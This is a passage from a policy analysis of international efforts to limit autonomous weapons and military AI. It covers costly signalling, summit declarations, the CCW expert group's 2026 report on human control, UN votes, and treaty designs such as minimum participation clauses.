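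The four signals differ in when a state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later. With tying hands, the state bears a cost only if it breaks its promise, for instance through lost reputation. With a sunk cost, it bears the cost at once, and with instalment costs, over time, whether or not it keeps the promise. With a reducible cost, it bears the cost at once but recovers it if it keeps the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state facing a restrained rival gets 3 from restraint and 5 from cheating. A signal that costs 3 changes those payoffs as follows.

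| Signal | State keeps the limit | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Tying hands | 3 | 2 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 2 |
| Instalment costs | 0 | 2 |
| Reducible cost | 3 | 2 |

Sunk and instalment costs leave cheating 2 points better than restraint. They could still reassure a rival if only an honest state would bear them, but Patell and Guest explain why a dishonest one would bear them too. If the rival will use the weapon unless it is reassured, both sides get 1 when reassurance fails. When it succeeds, a state that keeps the limit gets 3 and a state that cheats gets 5. Reassuring the rival is therefore worth 2 to the honest state and 4 to the cheat, so the cheat will bear any cost that the honest state would.

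A public promise ties a state's hands only if somebody discovers a breach and cares about it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They also doubt that foreign governments could punish a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful. The second doubt is much weaker for drones, because a state that cheats on a drone limit will still need allies and trade. But a public promise about drones has little force unless others can find out who chose the targets, so it works best alongside the sealed records.

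Reducible costs do not depend on public anger. In one version, a state hands assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. They admit that the right amount is hard to set, and that a powerful state might take its assets back by force. An army could instead train enough officers to approve every attack at its busiest times. It would get full value from that spending only if it kept using the officers to approve attacks, though a rich army might accept the waste.

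All these signals may become too weak as the technology improves. If better software raised the payoff from cheating from 5 to 9, a penalty of 3 would leave the cheat with 6, twice the payoff from restraint, so the penalty would have to exceed 6. An agreement on drones could raise the penalty or the deposit as the technology improves, because a sum fixed today may soon be too small.

Intentions can also change, as Germany's did over armed drones. Patell and Guest recommend regular diplomacy, which lets a government renew its assurances, although private promises are easy to make. They also suggest rules that would take time and public effort to undo. By that standard, the limits in the US Senate's draft law would be a stronger signal than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Patell and Guest list updating the directive as a possible signal of restraint, but warn that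 rivals might infer from it that the United States had new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work.

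## International talks on military AI and the design of an agreement

Governments have discussed limits on military AI at summits, in talks between the United States and China, and at the United Nations. They have produced several declarations and one detailed text, but no binding rule on autonomous weapons. American support has weakened since 2024, and a limit on weapons is worth much less to other states if the strongest military powers do not accept it.

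### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review whether new weapons are legal, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems throughout their life and keep the ability to switch off any that act in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. The United States gave up little, because Directive 3000.09 already required much of this. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before the declaration took effect in November 2023.

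A series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action there. A similar number endorsed a longer document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, as Dawn reported, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

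The change of government in Washington explains the American refusal better than military disadvantage, which can hardly be the reason because the Spanish document was not binding. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI. The United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to a UN press release. A government that opposes informal exchanges is probably objecting to the international process rather than to any particular limit.

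### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one point about military AI, which is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this on 16 November 2024 in a statement that is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

The statement by Biden and Xi also does not clearly cover AI systems that inform a decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI system had assessed the warning and told his superiors that it was almost certainly real, a human would still have decided whether to launch, but on false information. A 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France does cover this case, because it extends human control to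 all actions critical to informing such a decision. The General Assembly's 2025 demand for human control covers the command and communications systems as well.

States without nuclear weapons find it easy to ask for stricter limits. ETV Bharat reports that in December 2026, 75 states at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their nuclear weapons fully under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

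In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help when one side's system does something its government did not intend, though it sets no limit on weapons. If a drone crosses a border because of a software fault, a quick explanation may prevent the kind of escalation seen in the RAND war game.

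### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The most detailed text comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write the elements of an "instrument" but left open whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, in a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

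The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which the people in charge choose the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before the group adopted this definition, the chair said he understood it to depend on what a system can do, not on the purpose its designers had in mind. Under his reading, the definition applies if officers name only a class of target, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack. It does not apply if they identify a particular tank formation and send the weapon to attack it, because they have then chosen a "specific group of targets".

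The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was probably autonomous on the chair's reading, because its software chose a propane tank from a class of objects. Russia could still argue that its operators had chosen everything at the station as a single group. The reading also emphasizes capability, so an army cannot exempt a drone from the definition by promising to leave its search mode switched off.

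### What "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires

Earlier drafts relied on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this standard, people must be able to foresee and limit what a weapon will do, but when and how closely they control it depends on the situation. One question for delegates, reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether people could exercise this control before the weapon selected its target, as Britain's 2022 policy already allows.

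The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists five measures.

- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses what the law requires.
- Its users can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks it may make by itself.
- It cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, even through learning during the mission.
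- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. The limits on area and time can still prevent many mistakes, because they determine how many civilians the weapon encounters. Suppose three civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes 1% of them for military ones. Drones that search 400 square kilometres for two hours will encounter 2,400 civilian vehicles and misidentify about 24. If they search ten square kilometres for half an hour, they will encounter 15 and misidentify about one vehicle every six or seven missions. But the draft contains no figures, so a commander could claim that either search was suitably limited.

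The wording also weakened. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the draft of November 2024 prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control. A year later, such control was only "needed", and states "should" ensure it. In September 2026 the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment".

This change in word order affects the meaning. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that debate, Israel argued that the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a system while it operates. Britain supported the new order because human mechanisms are only one of the controls a force may need. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new.

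Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. As with France's change of doctrine, a difficulty in air defence became a reason to loosen the wording for all weapons.

Before joining the consensus, Turkey set limits on what the text would require of it. It said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It also said that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. For Turkey, these exclude the duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war that it has not joined. Under Turkey's reading, a weapon could act autonomously within parameters that a person had authorised. States would not have to share source code or training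 data, which would rule out some ways of checking compliance. Other governments have also limited their commitments. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations, and Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

Turkey and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, both accept that these laws do not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, only over its effects in a particular attack. But the ICRC considers the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon. As Turkey understands them, a state that ignores one of the measures breaks the law only if an older rule already required it.

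Under the adopted report, states should operate these weapons under responsible human command, set appropriate limits on targets, area and duration, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also have safeguards against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. France later listed the limit on systems changing their own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

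### The October vote and the November conference

The General Assembly decides by majority, so one state cannot block it. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions to call on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The committee had passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in each of the three previous years. The 2023 vote was 164 to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against (United Nations, 2023). The United States voted in favour that year. The votes were 161 to 3 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 to 5 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The full Assembly normally votes again in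 December, when a few states that missed the committee vote take part, so its final count may differ from 163. In 2025 the full Assembly voted 164 to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

The totals have therefore barely changed, but the opposition now includes the world's strongest military power. A vote for negotiations also commits a state to very little. By August 2026, just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

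The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ended early on Saturday 21 November. States arrived with very different plans for the experts' next task. 日本時事新聞 compares these plans with the result.

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
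| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal form is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The talks have moved forward, since the experts now have to write the instrument itself instead of its elements. They will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. But the decision does not use the word "negotiate", and the experts must again agree by consensus, which is hard to reach. If each of the CCW's 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. In practice, states do not decide independently, and many follow their allies.

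Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, A News reports. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which funds work on international law, described it as postponing the problem by two years, Africanews reports. Both have a point, because the mandate's value depends on what states do with it. The conference gives little reason for confidence, since it could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

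### Is existing law enough?

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They forbid attacks on civilians, attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm. In a working paper for the November conference, the United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications.

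The point about flexibility is reasonable, because a technical definition written in 2027 may be out of date by 2032. But the American plan would not have produced a first version until the end of 2029, later than either proposal for a protocol. The claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm may also be true of some. A drone that can reliably recognise a radar may hit fewer houses than artillery would. This is a reason to permit such weapons against radars, but it does not show they are safe to use against people.

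The strongest argument for new rules is that autonomous weapons may break existing rules against attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking such rules. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons. A supporter of the existing law could answer that a commander who sends a drone unable to recognise surrender is already breaking it. But that would be hard to prove, because lawyers would have to establish what the software could do and what the commander knew. If autonomous weapons were banned from targeting people, there would be much less to dispute.

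New rules would mainly affect governments that want to comply but interpret the law in their own favour, since they would not stop a government that is willing to break the old ones. At the preparatory meeting, Austria warned of a myriad of national interpretations. Scharre and Lamberth find that a limit's legal form makes little difference, which suggests that supporters should care more about clear content and the right members than about whether the document is binding. A clear political pledge that includes Russia and the United States could protect more people than a vague protocol without them.

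### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC has drafted wording for a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine convention. Under this ban, an autonomous drone could still attack a tank with its crew inside but could not target soldiers on foot.

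A second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while they are on board, but an autonomous weapon that has marked it as a target could strike after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Targeting the propane tank in Zaporizhzhia would violate this clause, but not a rule that protected only people from being chosen as targets.

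States would give up less military capability by banning autonomous weapons that target people than by banning all autonomous weapons. Air defence could continue as before, and terminal guidance would remain legal where an operator had chosen the particular target. Behind the front, where drones lose contact with their operators, armies mostly want to hit launchers, vehicles and radars. They would lose most at the front, where a country short of soldiers might want autonomous drones to stop an infantry attack under heavy jamming.

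Many of the 70 or so states that are ready to negotiate would probably join an agreement. The United States, Russia, India and Israel might not. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lex International names them as key opponents of negotiations. If Russia stayed out, a member next to it would face the same risk that led five countries to leave the mine convention. Investigators could look for a list of targets in a captured drone's code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but finding "person" on that list would not prove a breach, because a drone may need to recognise people to avoid them.

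### Rules on human control

Almost every state could accept the rules on human control as the experts adopted them, because states have already accepted them by consensus. Members would risk little if a rival stayed out, because they could keep their air defences and even weapons that search for targets, provided they limited the weapons appropriately. Because the rules allow so much, they would also do little to restrain an army determined to interpret them loosely.

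Even without numerical limits, rules on testing and training would be useful to armed forces that have not thought much about autonomy. A defence ministry that had to test its drones in realistic conditions and train officers to question a computer's output, even when it is presented as certain, might avoid errors like those of the Patriot crews. To achieve more, negotiators would have to add figures, such as a maximum area and duration for a search. Those figures would make breaches provable, but fewer states would join. More might accept the agreement if it set separate limits for towns and for ships at sea, where there are fewer civilians.

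### A pledge limited to nuclear launch

A nuclear pledge would need only the nine nuclear-armed states, and four have already made some version of it. Russia is the most important state that hasn't. It reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to help send launch orders if a strike has killed the country's leaders, so it may not want to answer questions about automation.

A state with survivable forces risks almost nothing by promising not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, even if a rival refuses to do the same. The gain is hard to estimate because nobody knows how likely a government is to hand over the decision, but the possible harm is so great that even a small reduction in the risk is worthwhile. The pledge would do more if it also covered AI in early warning, though neither version would affect the drones that already kill people. Covering early warning would be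 a bigger concession, because militaries have good reasons to want software that sorts satellite data quickly. Negotiators could allow the software but require a second source of evidence that does not depend on it.

### A treaty without the major powers

States frustrated by the CCW's consensus rule can negotiate outside it. Canada led the talks that produced the 1997 mine convention after CCW members failed to agree on a complete ban, and in 2008 Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could start with most of the 70 states. South Africa and South Korea warned the preparatory meeting against splitting the talks. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members to call for a conference on a new protocol. That conference might still have to decide by consensus.

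Without the major powers as members, the cluster munitions convention made the weapon unpopular among investors and buyers but did not keep it out of a major war. The United States never joined, yet the last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, partly because of the political climate. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, and in March 2025 Lithuania left the convention. Stigma may work less well against autonomous drones, because a factory that makes them can also make permitted drones.

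States with no dangerous neighbour, including most Latin American states, would risk little by joining and could keep the weapons out of their region. States near Russia would risk a great deal, and NATO members would have to decide whether their troops could fight alongside American units that used the weapons.

The CCW offers such states some protection that the mine convention does not. Under Article 7 of the CCW, members remain bound to one another in a war, but they are bound to an outsider only if it also accepts and applies the rules. On a plain reading, Finland could join a protocol banning a weapon and still use that weapon against Russia if Russia had rejected the protocol. The ICRC's draft might remove this option, because it would ban development as well as use and apply "in all circumstances". A weaker ban that covered only use would protect fewer people in a war with an outsider,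 but frightened states would be less likely to leave it.

### Entry into force only after key states join

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how a minimum participation clause can change what states want to do. Under such a clause, a treaty binds nobody until enough states have joined.

Suppose five military powers can use a weapon. Each gains 4 by using it and loses 2 for every other power that does. If all five use it, each ends up with 4 − 8 = −4, compared with 0 if none do.

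| Powers that have joined and restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −4 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | |

Under an ordinary treaty, a power always gets 4 more by staying out than by joining. If the four others have joined, for example, it gets 4 outside and 0 inside. If the treaty instead takes effect only when all five have joined, the fifth power can no longer benefit from the others' restraint while staying out. It gets 0 by joining, whereas refusing leaves every power with −4. The clause also protects the first power to sign, which gives up nothing until the rest have joined.

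A lower threshold makes the treaty easier to start but allows one power to exploit it. If four members are enough, each of the four gets −2, which is better than the −4 it would get without a treaty, but the fifth power gets 4 by staying out and has no reason to join. Each power would therefore like the others to join first.

Requiring every state to join before an agreement takes effect gives each one a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia revoked its own in 2023. Yet only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after 1998. A treaty that never enters into force can still strengthen a limit that most states already lose little by observing. Autonomous weapons are more useful in a war than nuclear tests, so they would be harder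 to limit this way.

The threshold for an agreement to take effect can also be based on states' share of the relevant activity, instead of requiring particular states to ratify. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. Negotiators could set a similar share for military drone production, although governments keep many of those figures secret. A simple count, such as the 20 ratifications each CCW protocol needed, would not help much because countries with no autonomous weapons could meet it.

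States also disagree about which rivals must join. Poland would want Russia in the treaty, India would want China and Pakistan, and a global list of required members that satisfied all of them could keep the treaty from taking effect, as happened with the test ban. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, suggests a solution. It was to bind states only after several conditions had been met, including ratification by the whole region, but any state could waive the conditions and be bound at once. Most did, but Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and were not bound until 1994. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly bind Norway immediately and Poland only once Russia had joined.

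With such a clause, a cautious military power could ratify a protocol and have no obligations under it until its rivals were bound as well. The clause would not make Russia join, and if Russia joined and cheated, Poland would still need a way to find out. The clause should therefore release members if a key state leaves or is shown to have broken the rules, and it would work best with the sealed records of attacks that Gubrud and Altmann propose. The clause also weakens the American case for a non-binding document. Governments can make political promises conditional too, but a treaty sets the conditions in advance and provides a public record of who has met them.
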